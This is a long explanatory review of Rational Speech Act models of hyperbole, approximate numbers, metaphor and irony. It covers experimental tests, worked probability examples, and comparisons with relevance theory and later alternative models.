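The affect prior also has to vary with the price. If buyers were equally likely to be annoyed at any price, L0 would learn nothing about the speaker's feeling from the number, and a speaker who wanted to convey annoyance would choose among the three numbers at random. On hearing "10,000", the listener would assign the three prices probabilities of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04, close to what he believed before she spoke. He would conclude that she probably wasn't telling him the price, but he would learn nothing about how she felt.

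### Why "500" means "about 500"

People also say things that are slightly false. Someone who paid 501 dollars for a watch will usually say it cost 500. In *Pragmatic Halos*, the linguist Peter Lasersohn described this as saying something untrue that is close enough to the truth for practical purposes. As a result, listeners tend to read round numbers as approximate and sharp numbers, such as 501, as exact, which is called the pragmatic halo.

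*On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* accepts Lasersohn's argument that a speaker who rounds a number to "500" says something literally false. If "by three" could literally mean "by about three", we could sensibly say that Mary was here by three but arrived a few minutes after three. That sounds like a contradiction, so the loose use must be literally false. The basic RSA model therefore has the same difficulty with ordinary rounding as with hyperbole.

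Manfred Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, begins with a Swiss road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find this absurdly precise, but they would find nothing odd about 100 metres. He explains the difference by what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who says "thirty-eight" probably means exactly thirty-eight, because "forty" is shorter and would have worked just as well as an approximation. "Forty" could be exact or approximate, but the approximate reading is more likely to be true because it covers several values instead of one. The argument only requires speakers to prefer simple expressions when they have a choice, without any general preference for approximate readings.

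Kao and colleagues build the same two ingredients into their model. They add the goal of conveying the price approximately, which rounds every price to the nearest ten, so a speaker with this goal treats 500 and 501 as the same price. They also penalize sharp numbers more than round ones. The speaker now has five possible goals, since she can convey the exact price, the approximate price, her feeling, or her feeling together with either kind of price.

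Suppose the watch cost either 500 or 501 dollars, with equal probability. The speaker is equally likely to want to give the exact price or an approximate one, and saying a sharp number takes one unit more effort than saying a round one. If she wants to be exact, she names the price. If she wants to be approximate, either number will do, and she says "500" 73% of the time because it takes less effort. A listener who hears "500" assigns probability 0.70 to 500 dollars and 0.30 to 501. A listener who hears "501" assigns 0.83 to 501 dollars and 0.17 to 500. If the two numbers took equal effort, he would assign 0.75 to the stated price in both cases. The approximate goal therefore makes his readings imprecise, and the difference in effort makes him read round numbers less precisely than sharp ones.

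This account treats a number as round if ten divides it. Krifka shows that this rule is incomplete. "Forty-five minutes" sounds approximate and "forty minutes" sounds precise, although forty is a shorter word and a multiple of ten. Similarly, "twenty-four hours" sounds more approximate than "twenty-three hours". He concludes that speakers also prefer the prominent units of a scale, such as a day or three quarters of an hour. The model's cost term could reflect this preference, but a modeller would have to set it separately for each scale.

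Rounding to the nearest ten also gives every number a halo of the same width, whether it is 50 or 10,000. *Rounding and magnitude* argues that larger numbers have wider halos, based partly on how often round numbers appear in two large collections of English text. In most conversations, people would accept "10,000 dollars" for a price of 10,040 dollars, but the model's approximate goal treats the two as different prices.

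*Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019) also explains loose numbers by their relevance to the question under discussion, but disputes the assumption that a loose reading is always weaker than the literal one. For example, the negative sentence "It didn't cost 500 dollars", read loosely, also rules out 501, so the loose reading is stronger than the literal one. The price model doesn't cover negative sentences, so it makes no prediction about this case.

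### Testing the model on kettles, watches and laptops

Kao and colleagues tested the model on the prices of electric kettles, watches and laptops, which people expect to cost very different amounts. They used 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, each paired with a nearby non-round price such as 501 dollars. All participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

They first measured the background knowledge. One group of 30 people rated how likely somebody was to buy each item at each price. Another 30 read the price that a buyer had paid and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. Neither group read anything that the buyer had said. *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the resulting numbers for the kettle:

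| Price, with its sharp neighbour | Prior | Chance of finding it too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, 120 people read 15 short scenarios each. For example, someone buys a watch, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and the buyer answers with a price. Participants rated how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive, and then how likely it was to have cost each of ten prices. The less plausible the stated price was for an item, the more probability they gave to lower prices. They also interpreted sharp numbers more exactly than round ones. Both effects were statistically significant.

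The correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' average ratings was 0.968. Kao and colleagues chose two parameters to match the same data, so the model did not strictly predict the ratings.

One parameter was the extra effort of saying a sharp number instead of a round one. The other, λ, adjusts for how people use rating scales. People tend to avoid the ends of a slider, so someone who thinks a price almost impossible may still rate it a little above zero. The paper describes multiplying each predicted probability by λ and then rescaling the results to add up to 1, but the rescaling would cancel λ out. Franke's (2018) lecture slides on the study, *Non-literal interpretation of number words*, instead raise each probability to a power. At the fitted power of 0.25, a price with 81 times the predicted probability of another ends up only three times as likely. This brings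 the model's predictions much closer to the flatter ratings that people give.

Kao and colleagues first chose both parameters to maximise the correlation, which gave a correlation of 0.974 and a cost ratio of 1.3. They then chose them again to match the size of the halo effect, which gave the published correlation of 0.968 and a ratio of 3.4. Any ratio between 1.1 and 3.7 would have produced about as good a correlation, so the overall fit is weak evidence about the cost of sharp numbers. The halo result rests on a separate comparison, which the researchers used to set that cost. In the watch example, with a ratio of 3.4, the listener gives the stated price a probability of 0.68 after "500" and 0.93 after "501".

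A correlation is also unaffected by differences of scale. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found an average gap of 0.044 between the 2014 model's probabilities and the participants'. That gap is not negligible, because the probabilities of the ten prices sum to 1 and so average 0.1.

The more useful evidence comes from removing parts of the model to see which results disappear:

| Change to the model | What happens |
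|---|---|
| The speaker always wants to convey the price | The listener reads "1,000" literally |
| Goals differ only in precision | The listener reads "1,000" as 1,000 or 1,001 |
| Goals are price or affect, with no approximate version | The listener prefers plausible prices, but halo disappears |
| All prices are equally likely beforehand | Hyperbole no longer depends on the item |
| Round and sharp numbers cost the same | The listener reads both equally exactly |
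| Affect has nothing to do with price | Hyperbole conveys no more feeling than a literal price |

Each failure is the one the formulas predict, which is a stronger result than the single correlation. The comparisons show that this model needs all its parts, but not that every successful model must have them. The rival model that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues propose leaves out affect and comes nearly as close to the price ratings, with an average gap of 0.047.

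Kao and colleagues assumed in all these comparisons that every goal is equally likely. The effect of this assumption depends on how the modeller divides up the goals. In the kettle example with two goals, the listener gave the literal price a probability of 0.12. Adding a third goal, to convey both price and feeling, raises this to 0.18, because a speaker with that goal also has to name the true price.

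The effect is larger with the full set of goals. Using the textbook's priors for the kettle, its five equally likely goals and its extra cost of one unit for sharp numbers, the listener who hears "10,000" assigns a probability of about 0.40 to a price of around 50 dollars and 0.39 to a price of around 10,000, which is high for a kettle. Four of the five goals involve the price, and under all four a speaker would say "10,000" only if the kettle had cost about that much. The chapter invites students to examine the listener's conclusions about price and to amend the model if they find them unintuitive. One obvious amendment is to make the affect goal more likely. The scenarios would justify it, since the friend has just asked whether the item was expensive, which is a question about the buyer's opinion as much as about the price.

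### Does exaggeration convey more than the price does?

The model predicts that a buyer's exaggeration gives the listener evidence of her annoyance beyond what he would infer from the kettle's price. In the three-price example, a listener who knows only that she paid 500 dollars assumes a probability of 0.60 that she found the price too high. That probability is 0.61 if she paid 500 and says "500", and 1 if she paid 500 and says "10,000".

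Kao and colleagues tested this with another 160 people, who each read 30 scenarios. This time the participants knew the true price. They read, for example, that a buyer had paid 500 dollars for an item and told a friend that it cost 10,000. They then rated how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive. For the same true price, they gave higher ratings when the buyer exaggerated than when the buyer stated the price correctly.

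The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.775. This is lower than the result for prices, but in one respect it is better evidence, because Kao and colleagues kept their earlier parameters instead of fitting them to the new data. The ratings were also noisier. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into halves, the average correlation between the halves was 0.833, and they conclude that the model captures most of the reliable variation.

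That is fair, but a model could reach a correlation above 0.833, because averages over all the participants are more reliable than averages over half of them. If 0.833 is the raw figure, the standard Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of about 0.91 for the full averages. The model would then account for roughly two thirds of the variation that isn't noise, and something it lacks, such as degrees of annoyance, would account for the other third.

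Kao and colleagues asked only whether the buyer thought the price was too high, because earlier research had found that people use hyperbole more often to complain than to praise. Somebody who boasts that her laptop "cost nothing" is also exaggerating, but the experiment could not test such understatements because its lowest price was 50 dollars. Participants also could not choose any price between 51 dollars and a little under 500, the range where most people would probably place an annoyingly expensive kettle. The three items have nevertheless become a standard test, and Tsvilodub and colleagues later used them on language models.

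## Does the same reasoning explain metaphor and irony?

In the price model, a listener who can't believe the stated price can still infer how the buyer feels, because he knows how people react to such prices. *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding* (Kao, Bergen and Goodman, 2014) applies the same idea to sentences like "He is a whale". This sentence puts a man in the wrong category, and the listener uses what he knows about whales to infer what the speaker means.

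### "He is a whale"

A meaning in this model consists of a category, whale or person, and three features that the man may or may not have. For the whale, the features are large, graceful and majestic. The speaker always wants to convey one feature, and the listener doesn't know which. As with prices, she succeeds if the literal listener, L0, forms a correct belief about that feature. L0 believes whatever category she names and guesses the features from it.

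The first two columns of numbers below come from ratings reproduced in *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, which supply L0's information about whales and people. The last two columns give L1's results when alpha is 3 and the prior probability that the man really is a whale is 0.01.

| Feature | If a whale | If a person | After "He is a whale" | The same reply to "Is he large?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
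| Large | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Graceful | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Majestic | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Suppose the speaker wants to convey the man's size. L0 assigns a probability of 0.75 to his being large after hearing "whale" and 0.47 after hearing "person", so if he is large, a speaker with alpha at 3 says "whale" 81% of the time. If he isn't large, she says it 9% of the time. A listener who knew she was talking about size would therefore put the probability that he is large at 0.89. L1 has to allow for her meaning grace or majesty instead, which lowers that probability to 0.60. A question about size raises the probability of the size goal from one third to 0.6, and the probability that the man is large to 0.71.

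L1 also concludes, with probability 0.99, that the man is a person, which is almost exactly what L1 believed beforehand. None of the speaker's goals is to convey the category, so L1 learns very little about it from her choice of "whale". Adding such a goal, as likely as each of the other three, would only lower the figure to 0.98.

### Animals, adjectives and 49 readers

Kao and colleagues took 32 common animals from a website for learners of English and asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to type the first adjective that came to mind for each. After dropping colour words and merging synonyms, they kept the three most popular adjectives per animal. These were scary, dangerous and mean for sharks, and small, strong and busy for ants. Another 60 people rated how likely an animal, or a man, was to have each combination of the three features or their opposites. On average, they gave the features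 a probability of 0.61 for the animal and 0.48 for the man. Because this gap is modest, the whale metaphor moves L1 only a little.

In the main experiment, 49 people read short conversations about a man one of the speakers had recently met. The speaker's friend asked either "What is he like?" or a specific question such as "Is he scary?", and the reply was either literal or a metaphor. Participants then rated how likely the man was to have each of three features. A literal reply raised the rating of only the feature it affirmed. A metaphor raised all three ratings, but it raised the rating of the most popular feature less than a literal reply did. Asking the specific question raised that feature's rating further after a metaphor, as the model predicts, but had no significant effect after a literal reply.

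The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.6 over all 192 combinations of metaphor, feature and question, and at 0.7 for the most popular feature alone. Kao and colleagues had fitted three parameters to these data: alpha, the prior for the animal category and the probability of the goal that the question suggests. A regression with the same background ratings and four parameters reached 0.45, so the pragmatic reasoning does improve the predictions. But given that participants' ratings had a reliability of 0.83, the model accounts for only a little over two fifths of the variation that isn't noise, a much poorer fit than the price model's.

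Kao and colleagues also note that the metaphorical reading does not reliably hold when the listener reasons beyond L1. They left the explanation for later work.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

Linglib (2026) is a library of linguistic theories written for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. A researcher who runs an RSA model gets its output only for the inputs she tries. In Lean, she can prove general claims about the model, and if she later changes a definition, Lean shows which proofs no longer work.

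Linglib contains proofs of six predictions for the whale example. After hearing the metaphor, L1 infers that the man is a person and that each of the three features is more likely present than absent. A question about size raises the probability that the man is large. L1 also infers that the man is a person from the literal sentence "He is a person."

The proofs use the rated features, with alpha fixed at 3 and the whale prior at 0.01. They show that the predictions follow from the equations at those values, but they don't show whether the predictions hold at other values or how closely people's ratings match. Kao and colleagues found that a metaphor raises each feature above its prior, but two of the theorems prove only that a feature is more likely than not, which was already barely true of "graceful" and "majestic" before anyone mentioned a whale. The arithmetic in the table shows that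 the model correctly predicts a rise in both features, but these theorems don't prove it. Linglib's maintainers call it an experiment in "AI for Linguistics" and invite readers to report inaccuracies.

### What else the speaker could have called him

The model's predictions were furthest from participants' judgments for "He is an ant", where the model gave "strong" a high probability and participants gave it a lower one. Kao and colleagues suspected that people were thinking of other animals the speaker could have named. A speaker who wanted to convey strength could have said "He is an ox", so her choice of "ant" suggests that she meant something else. Adding the ox to the model lowered the probability of "strong". They couldn't do this for all 32 animals because each had its own three features, so the model couldn't compare, for example, an ant with a whale.

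The model's predictions also depend on which literal alternatives the speaker has. If she could just as easily say "He is large", then even a listener who knew that she was talking about size would give "large" a probability of only 0.73 after hearing "whale", down from 0.89. A speaker who wants to convey a single feature usually does better to name it. Metaphors may be useful for conveying several features at once, but the model doesn't include that goal.

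Mayn and Demberg (2022), in *Pragmatics of Metaphor Revisited*, rebuilt the model so that the speaker chooses among animals. Each of the 20 animals has all 20 features to some degree, based on ratings from 124 people. The speaker prefers animals for which the relevant feature stands out, and a feature can stand out by being very untypical. The 2014 model cannot represent this because it includes only a fox's most typical features. If somebody asks whether John is loyal and the answer is "He is a fox", the listener in the new model can conclude that John is disloyal.

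They tested this on 100 people, dropping three who seemed to answer at random. Participants read a question and a metaphor, then rated how far John had the feature and how certain they were of their interpretation, both out of 100:

| How typical the feature is of the animal | Example reply to "Is John loyal?" | Degree | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very typical | "He is a dog" | 77 | 70 |
| Neither | "He is a sloth" | 41 | 45 |
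| Very untypical | "He is a snake" | 21 | 61 |

So people do read some metaphors in reverse, and they find the middle cases confusing. Their degree ratings also tracked the animals' typicality, with a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that a metaphor conveys both whether somebody has a feature and how much of it. A few replies showed competition between animals. When the question was whether John was weak and the answer was "He is a sloth", participants concluded that he was lazy. Mayn and Demberg's explanation is that a speaker who meant "weak" would have picked an animal that people associate with weakness.

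Their model's probabilities correlated with the certainty ratings at 0.5, against at most 0.26 for the 2014 model on the same data. The comparison is not quite even, because they had to adapt the older model to features it was not built for, though they report the most favourable of several adaptations. A correlation of 0.5 is still a weak fit. For example, the model predicted that "He is a mule" would convey that a man isn't sly, since mules aren't, but participants gave this reading almost no credence, presumably because the phrase "stubborn as a mule" came to mind instead.

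The best fit also came when the question made no difference to the speaker's goal, which seems to contradict the 2014 result. This is probably because of the study's design. The answer form already had the adjective from the question selected, and Mayn and Demberg analysed only interpretations that at least ten participants shared. That left only two cases where people had settled on a different feature.

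### Workers, ants and philosophers

In both models the probabilities of the speaker's goals are numbers that the researchers fit to the answers. Carenini, Schaeken and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Fully Interpretable and More Scalable RSA Model for Metaphor Understanding*, objected that this offers no explanation of where the goals come from. They replaced the fitted numbers with a relevance term, R(g | t), which measures how typical the feature *g* is of the topic *t*, the thing the metaphor describes:

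$$P_{L_1}(c, f \mid u) \propto P(c) \, P(f \mid c) \sum_g R(g \mid t) \, P_{S_1}(u \mid g, f)$$

In this formula, *c* is the category and *f* is the set of features. In "Workers are ants", diligence is typical of workers, so the listener thinks the speaker is likely to be talking about it. This makes the model easier to interpret because a reader can trace the goals back to ratings of the topic. To make the model scale, Carenini and colleagues found alpha with a standard optimisation algorithm instead of trying values by hand.

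They tested the model on 24 Italian metaphors about groups of people, using 59 features. One group supplied the features, a second rated how typical each was of every topic and vehicle (the thing the topic is compared to), and a third, of 40 people, chose one feature as the interpretation of each metaphor. The model's probabilities correlated with the distribution of people's choices at 0.64 on average. Removing the relevance term lowered the correlation to 0.55, while setting alpha the old way lowered it only to 0.62. The new account of goals therefore contributed much more than the new way of learning alpha.

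The algorithm set alpha at 44.43, far above the 3 that suited the animals, probably because of how Carenini and colleagues scaled the ratings. Each concept's typicality values add up to 1 over 59 features, so they lie close together, and it takes a high power to make the strongest ones stand out. Carenini and colleagues treat alpha as a stable trait of speakers, but a value that depends this much on the scale of the inputs is hard to interpret that way. They also chose it using 18 of the 24 metaphors, so the 0.64 mostly reflects fit to the same data used to set alpha.

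The average covers two groups of metaphors with very different results. For half of the metaphors, the intended feature appears in standard lists of what people associate with the vehicle, as elegance does for "Dancers are swans". The correlation for these was 0.80, and the model's top interpretation matched people's for seven of the 12. For the other half, the correlation was 0.48, with four matches. Participants associated "Philosophers are airplanes" with creativity, flight and wisdom, while the model produced size, power and competence.

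Carenini and colleagues compare their result with correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 for the two earlier models, but those are best cases. The 0.70 covers only the most popular feature of each animal, and Mayn and Demberg got 0.59 after leaving out the three metaphors that fitted worst. Over all the data, the correlations were 0.6 and 0.5. The three studies asked people different things about different metaphors, so we can't tell from these numbers which model is best.

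### Saying "terrible" on a beautiful day

Irony poses a different problem because the speaker's words express the opposite of what she feels. Suppose someone looks out at a perfect summer's day and says, "The weather is terrible." In the price model, the buyer either thinks the price is too high or doesn't, and she can exaggerate to make a bad feeling clearer. But if feelings are only positive or negative, a speaker who likes the weather has no reason to say "terrible", because L0 would infer both the wrong weather and the wrong feeling. L1 therefore concludes either that the weather really is terrible or that she is unhappy with it.

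Kao and Goodman (2015) solved this in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* by giving affect a second dimension. Psychologists commonly describe emotions by their valence (how positive or negative they are) and their arousal (how intense they are). People feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, and not very strongly about weather that is just OK. A speaker who wants to convey only that she feels strongly can therefore say either "terrible" or "amazing", and L0 will be right about her arousal.

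A worked example shows the difference this makes. It uses approximate values that Linglib takes from Kao and Goodman's graphs for a pleasant day, with alpha at 1. The speaker may want to convey the weather, her valence or her arousal, and the listener hears "terrible":

| Listener's belief | Before she speaks | With the arousal goal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather is amazing | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
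| The weather is good | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| The weather is OK or worse | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| She feels positive | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| She feels strongly | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

L1 infers that the speaker is unhappy about fairly good weather if the model omits the arousal goal, and delighted if the model includes it. Linglib contains proofs of both results at these values, and of the prediction that L1 interprets the same sentence literally on a stormy day.

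The table also shows where the ironic reading comes from. Her remark lowers the probability that she is pleased only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.84, and the listener still thinks she is pleased mainly because he can see the weather. He learns from "terrible" that she feels strongly. In Grice's account, by contrast, the listener turns the sentence into its opposite. A speaker who wants to convey strong feeling is equally likely to say "terrible" or "amazing", since L0 would infer strong feeling from either. The model therefore explains how a listener can understand the irony, but doesn't explain why a speaker would choose it over the plain truth.

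### Nine pictures of the weather

To measure the listener's background knowledge, Kao and Goodman showed 49 people nine pictures: three of sunshine, three of cloud and three of rain or snow. Participants rated how a character called Ann would judge the weather, from terrible to amazing, and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. Principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which ratings vary together, yielded two dimensions that matched valence and arousal. Valence accounted for 69% of the variation and arousal for 14%.

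Another 59 people saw the same pictures, with Ann describing the weather to a friend as terrible, bad, OK, good or amazing. They rated how ironic she was being, what she really thought of the weather and how she felt. "Terrible" scored 0.90 for irony with one sunny picture and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather pictures. In bad weather, people took the word as an exaggeration and concluded that the weather was merely bad. A single model predicts both the ironic and the exaggerated readings.

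Kao and Goodman fitted alpha and the probabilities of the goals to these answers, then compared the model with simpler ones. The correlations with people's ratings were:

| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every sentence literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores what Ann says | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
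| Estimated ceiling, given noise | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A listener who ignores Ann's words and just looks at the weather already does well, so the 0.86 for weather is less impressive than it seems. The valence column is better evidence. With one dimension of affect, the model predicts Ann's feelings less accurately than if it ignored her words. With two, it reaches the ceiling. Valence is also the most important thing for a listener to get right about an ironic remark. The model has no category for irony, yet the distance between the valence of Ann's words and the valence it infers correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of how ironic she was.

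Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model captures neither of two older theories of irony. In the first, an ironic speaker echoes an earlier claim or expectation that has turned out false, as when someone repeats a cheerful forecast in the rain. In the second, the speaker pretends to be the kind of person who would say such a thing. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues later reanalysed the weather data with their model of a listener who considers which figure of speech the speaker is using.

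### Features that neither word has

Kao and Goodman (2016), in *Empirical and Computational Approaches to Metaphor and Figurative Meaning*, claim that one framework predicts people's interpretations of hyperbole, irony and metaphor with high accuracy. This is somewhat overstated for metaphor. The inference is the same in all three, but the modeller has to supply different knowledge each time. Irony needs only one more dimension of affect than the price model. Metaphor needs categories, a list of features for each and, judging by the later studies, degrees, rival vehicles and some account of which features matter for the topic. In all the models, the modeller also has to specify which dimensions are in play, and Kao and Goodman left open how people work this out.

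The hardest metaphors to explain convey something that isn't on any such list. *Metaphor and the 'Emergent Property' Problem* (Wilson and Carston, 2008) discusses "That surgeon is a butcher", which suggests that the surgeon is dangerously incompetent, though butchers generally aren't. In the RSA model, if butchers are no more likely than anyone else to be incompetent, saying "butcher" doesn't help a speaker convey incompetence, and L1 learns nothing about the surgeon's competence from the word. The price model failed in the same way when buyers were equally likely to be annoyed at any price.

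"Robert is a bulldozer" raises a related difficulty. It conveys that Robert ignores other people's feelings, which a bulldozer can't literally do. If a modeller asked people how typical insensitivity is of bulldozers, they might rate it highly, but they would be answering metaphorically. The ratings would then already contain part of what the model was supposed to explain. Some of the animal ratings may have this problem, since "sly" and "majestic" are descriptions of people that we extend to foxes and whales.

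Wilson and Carston work in relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation with enough useful implications to justify the effort of finding it. They argue that such emergent features come from ordinary inference and need no special mechanism, and that there is no sharp boundary between metaphor, hyperbole and loose talk. This view resembles RSA, but the inference they describe combines several pieces of knowledge, such as how a butcher cuts meat and how a surgeon ought to cut, whereas the RSA models look up a single number for each feature.

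These cases are not rare. Wilson and Carston cite experiments in which some people listed the features of two nouns separately and others listed what a metaphor combining them conveyed. Most of the features listed for the metaphor had not been listed for either noun. Qiu argues that an account of poetic metaphors should also make room for mental images, impressions and emotions. A model that chooses among 59 features cannot represent a mental image.

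## Must the listener work out why the speaker is not being literal?

In the models of prices, metaphor and irony, the listener interprets a false sentence by inferring what the speaker wanted to convey. The researcher must decide beforehand which feelings or features speakers might care about, and the list used for kettle prices did not work for remarks about the weather. Other accounts do not use this approach. In some, the meanings of words can vary. In another, listeners do not expect literal truth at all, and in a recent one, the listener works out which figure of speech the speaker is using.

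### Uncertainty about what words mean

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, started from a puzzle that involves no falsehood. "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" have roughly the same literal meaning, but the longer sentence tends to suggest that he won't finish it. The basic RSA model can't explain this, because, as Bergen and colleagues prove, every listener in the chain interprets two utterances identically if they are literally true in the same states. The speaker uses the longer sentence less often because it takes more effort, but the preference for the shorter one is the same in every state, so the listener learns nothing from it.

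Their solution is to make L1 unsure about the lexicon, the table that records in which states each utterance is true. He considers the ordinary lexicon along with every lexicon that narrows some of its meanings. Each lexicon *L* has its own literal listener and its own speaker, and L1 averages over them:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \sum_{L} P(L) \, P_{S_1}(u \mid s, L)$$

In the cookie example, "some" can keep its ordinary meaning, narrow to "some but not all" or narrow to "all". Suppose these are equally likely and alpha is 1. The speaker can also fall back on a very costly utterance that is always true. These are the chances that she says "some":

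| What "some" means | If Alex ate only some | If Alex ate all |
|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary meaning | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Some but not all" | 1 | 0 |
| "All" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2 | 0.83 |

L1 therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 2 ÷ 2.83, or 0.71, slightly less than the 0.75 in the basic model. The two narrowed meanings are equally likely, so they don't favour the implicature by themselves. The implicature arises because a speaker who knows that Alex ate everything can also say "all".

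The extension helps more with pairs like the homework sentences. Suppose a short phrase and a long one could each mean something common or something rare. The common meaning is twice as likely, alpha is 4 and the long phrase has a cost 1 unit higher. After hearing the long phrase, L1 raises the probability of the rare meaning only from 0.33 to 0.38, but L2 gives it 0.62 and L3 gives it 0.98. This happens because a speaker with the rare meaning in mind gains more from a precise phrase, since a short phrase that is vague still leads L0 to the common meaning two times in three.

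Bergen and colleagues also ran an experiment on such a pair. Participants read that Laura had received ten letters and might not have had time to check them all. She then said that either "some" or "some or all" of them had cheques inside. Significantly more people concluded that she had looked inside all ten when she said "some" than when she said "some or all". The extended model predicts this difference, but the basic model can't, because both phrases are true in the same states.

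None of this produces nonliteral language, however. A narrowed meaning is true only in states where the ordinary meaning is also true, so "a million years" can't narrow to "an hour". A modeller could let the listener consider wider meanings, such as one in which "10,000 dollars" covers any high price, and the same formula would still work. But the modeller would have to specify the wider meaning, which is most of what a theory of hyperbole should explain.

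### Words that are true to a degree

The proof that the basic listener can never reach a nonliteral interpretation depends on multiplying by zero. In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) removed the zeros for a different purpose, to explain why people say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. Their model gives an utterance a value between 0 and 1 for each object, depending on how well it describes that object.

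Suppose there are three pins: a big blue one, a big red one and a small blue one. "Small" has a value of 0.8 for the small pin and 0.2 for the big ones. Colour words are more precise, with values of 0.99 for a match and 0.01 otherwise. The value of a two-adjective phrase is the product of the adjectives' values. L0 then gives the small blue pin a probability of 0.67 after "small" and 0.80 after "small blue", so the redundant word helps the listener. The published table has 0.48 and 0.50 instead, which result from exponentiating the values before normalising them, but the extra word helps there too. Adding "big" to "red" helps little or not at all, because "red" is already reliable.

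With alpha at 30, the speaker in the published example says "small blue" 79% of the time. This matches how often people added a redundant colour word in an earlier experiment because Degen and colleagues chose the values to approximate its results.

They also point out that a graded value is equivalent to a true-or-false meaning with some randomness in it. Their approach is therefore closely related to lexical uncertainty. In Bergen and colleagues' model, however, the speaker knows which meaning L0 will use, and only L1 has to guess. With graded values, the speaker can't be sure how L0 will apply a word, so she adds another.

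Graded values let a listener consider states in which the sentence is false, but don't determine which of these states the speaker has in mind. Degen and colleagues developed them for picking out objects and didn't apply them to figures of speech.

### No expectation of literal truth

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory rejects the idea that literal meaning is a norm from which speakers sometimes depart. In *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors*, they describe human languages as "grossly defective as codes", because a sentence never fully determines what its speaker means and is only evidence from which the hearer infers it. In their example, Mary is angry with Peter and doesn't want to talk to him. She could open a newspaper, put a finger to her lips or say, "I am deaf and dumb." Each of these makes Peter think of not talking, and he infers the rest. The false sentence needs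 no special treatment, since even if she said "I won't talk to you", he would have to infer for how long and whether she was making a threat or a prediction.

Relevance guides this inference. An interpretation is more relevant when it yields more useful conclusions and takes less effort to reach. Anyone who speaks to us implies that listening will be worth the effort, so hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. The literal interpretation need not come first. Hearers also adjust the meanings of words, for example by narrowing "drink" to alcoholic drinks or loosening "square" to include roughly square things. Literal use therefore lies on the same continuum as loose talk, hyperbole and metaphor.

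*Loose Talk* also criticises Grice for treating figures of speech as breaches of a norm of truthfulness. Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that hearers expect relevance instead of truthfulness, and that literal, loose and figurative speech all raise this expectation. On their view, the friend who hears about the million-year wait doesn't have to reject the literal reading before he understands her.

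RSA modellers reply that the speaker's goals already formalise relevance. Degen defines the relevance of an utterance as the amount of information it gives about the question under discussion. This accounts for one of Sperber and Wilson's own examples, in which a caterer making lunch for ten people needs to know how many want the vegetarian menu. "Three of them are vegetarian" is more relevant to her than "Three of them are Buddhists", although being told that somebody is a Buddhist is usually more informative. Suppose each Buddhist has a 60% chance of being vegetarian and the other seven guests certainly eat meat. If three guests are vegetarian, L0's surprisal at this is 0 after the first sentence and about 1.5 nats after the second. A speaker whose goal is to convey the number of vegetarian meals will therefore prefer the first.

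But this covers only part of what Sperber and Wilson mean by relevance. An utterance can also be relevant by raising a doubt, suggesting a course of action or correcting a mistake, and RSA requires the modeller to list the possible questions in advance. Relevance theory also considers the hearer's effort, while the cost term in RSA represents the speaker's. Sperber and Wilson note that a brochure with biographies of all ten guests might contain the same fact but would be less relevant, because the caterer would have to search for it. However, relevance theory puts no numbers on conclusions or effort, so, like Grice's theory, it makes no graded predictions.

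RSA and relevance theory disagree less about literal meaning than they seem to. The literal listener, L0, is part of a calculation, and RSA modellers don't claim that people consider the literal meaning before any other. But the calculation requires every word to have a fixed literal meaning, which it keeps throughout. In relevance theory, by contrast, a hearer who understands "He is a whale" has given "whale" a new meaning for the occasion.

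### Recognising the figure of speech

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object to the affect model on practical grounds. In one example, a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a pupil who did poorly in her entrance exam. He may be frustrated, joking, checking whether the head teacher is listening or using a stock phrase. They argue that a model can interpret the remark without working out why he said it, as long as it allows for irony.

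They call irony, hyperbole and similar devices rhetorical strategies, and count literal speech as another. Each strategy *r* has a rhetorical function, f_r(c, m, u), which returns a number between 0 and 1. This number measures how well the utterance *u* fits the meaning *m* in the context *c* when the speaker is using that strategy. It replaces the test of literal truth in L0's formula:

$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c, u, r) \propto f_r(c, m, u) \times P(m \mid c)$$

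The speaker and the pragmatic listener follow as usual for each strategy. The listener then averages over the strategies, weighting each by how likely it is given the context and the utterance:

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c, u) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid c, u) \, P_{L_1}(m \mid c, u, r)$$

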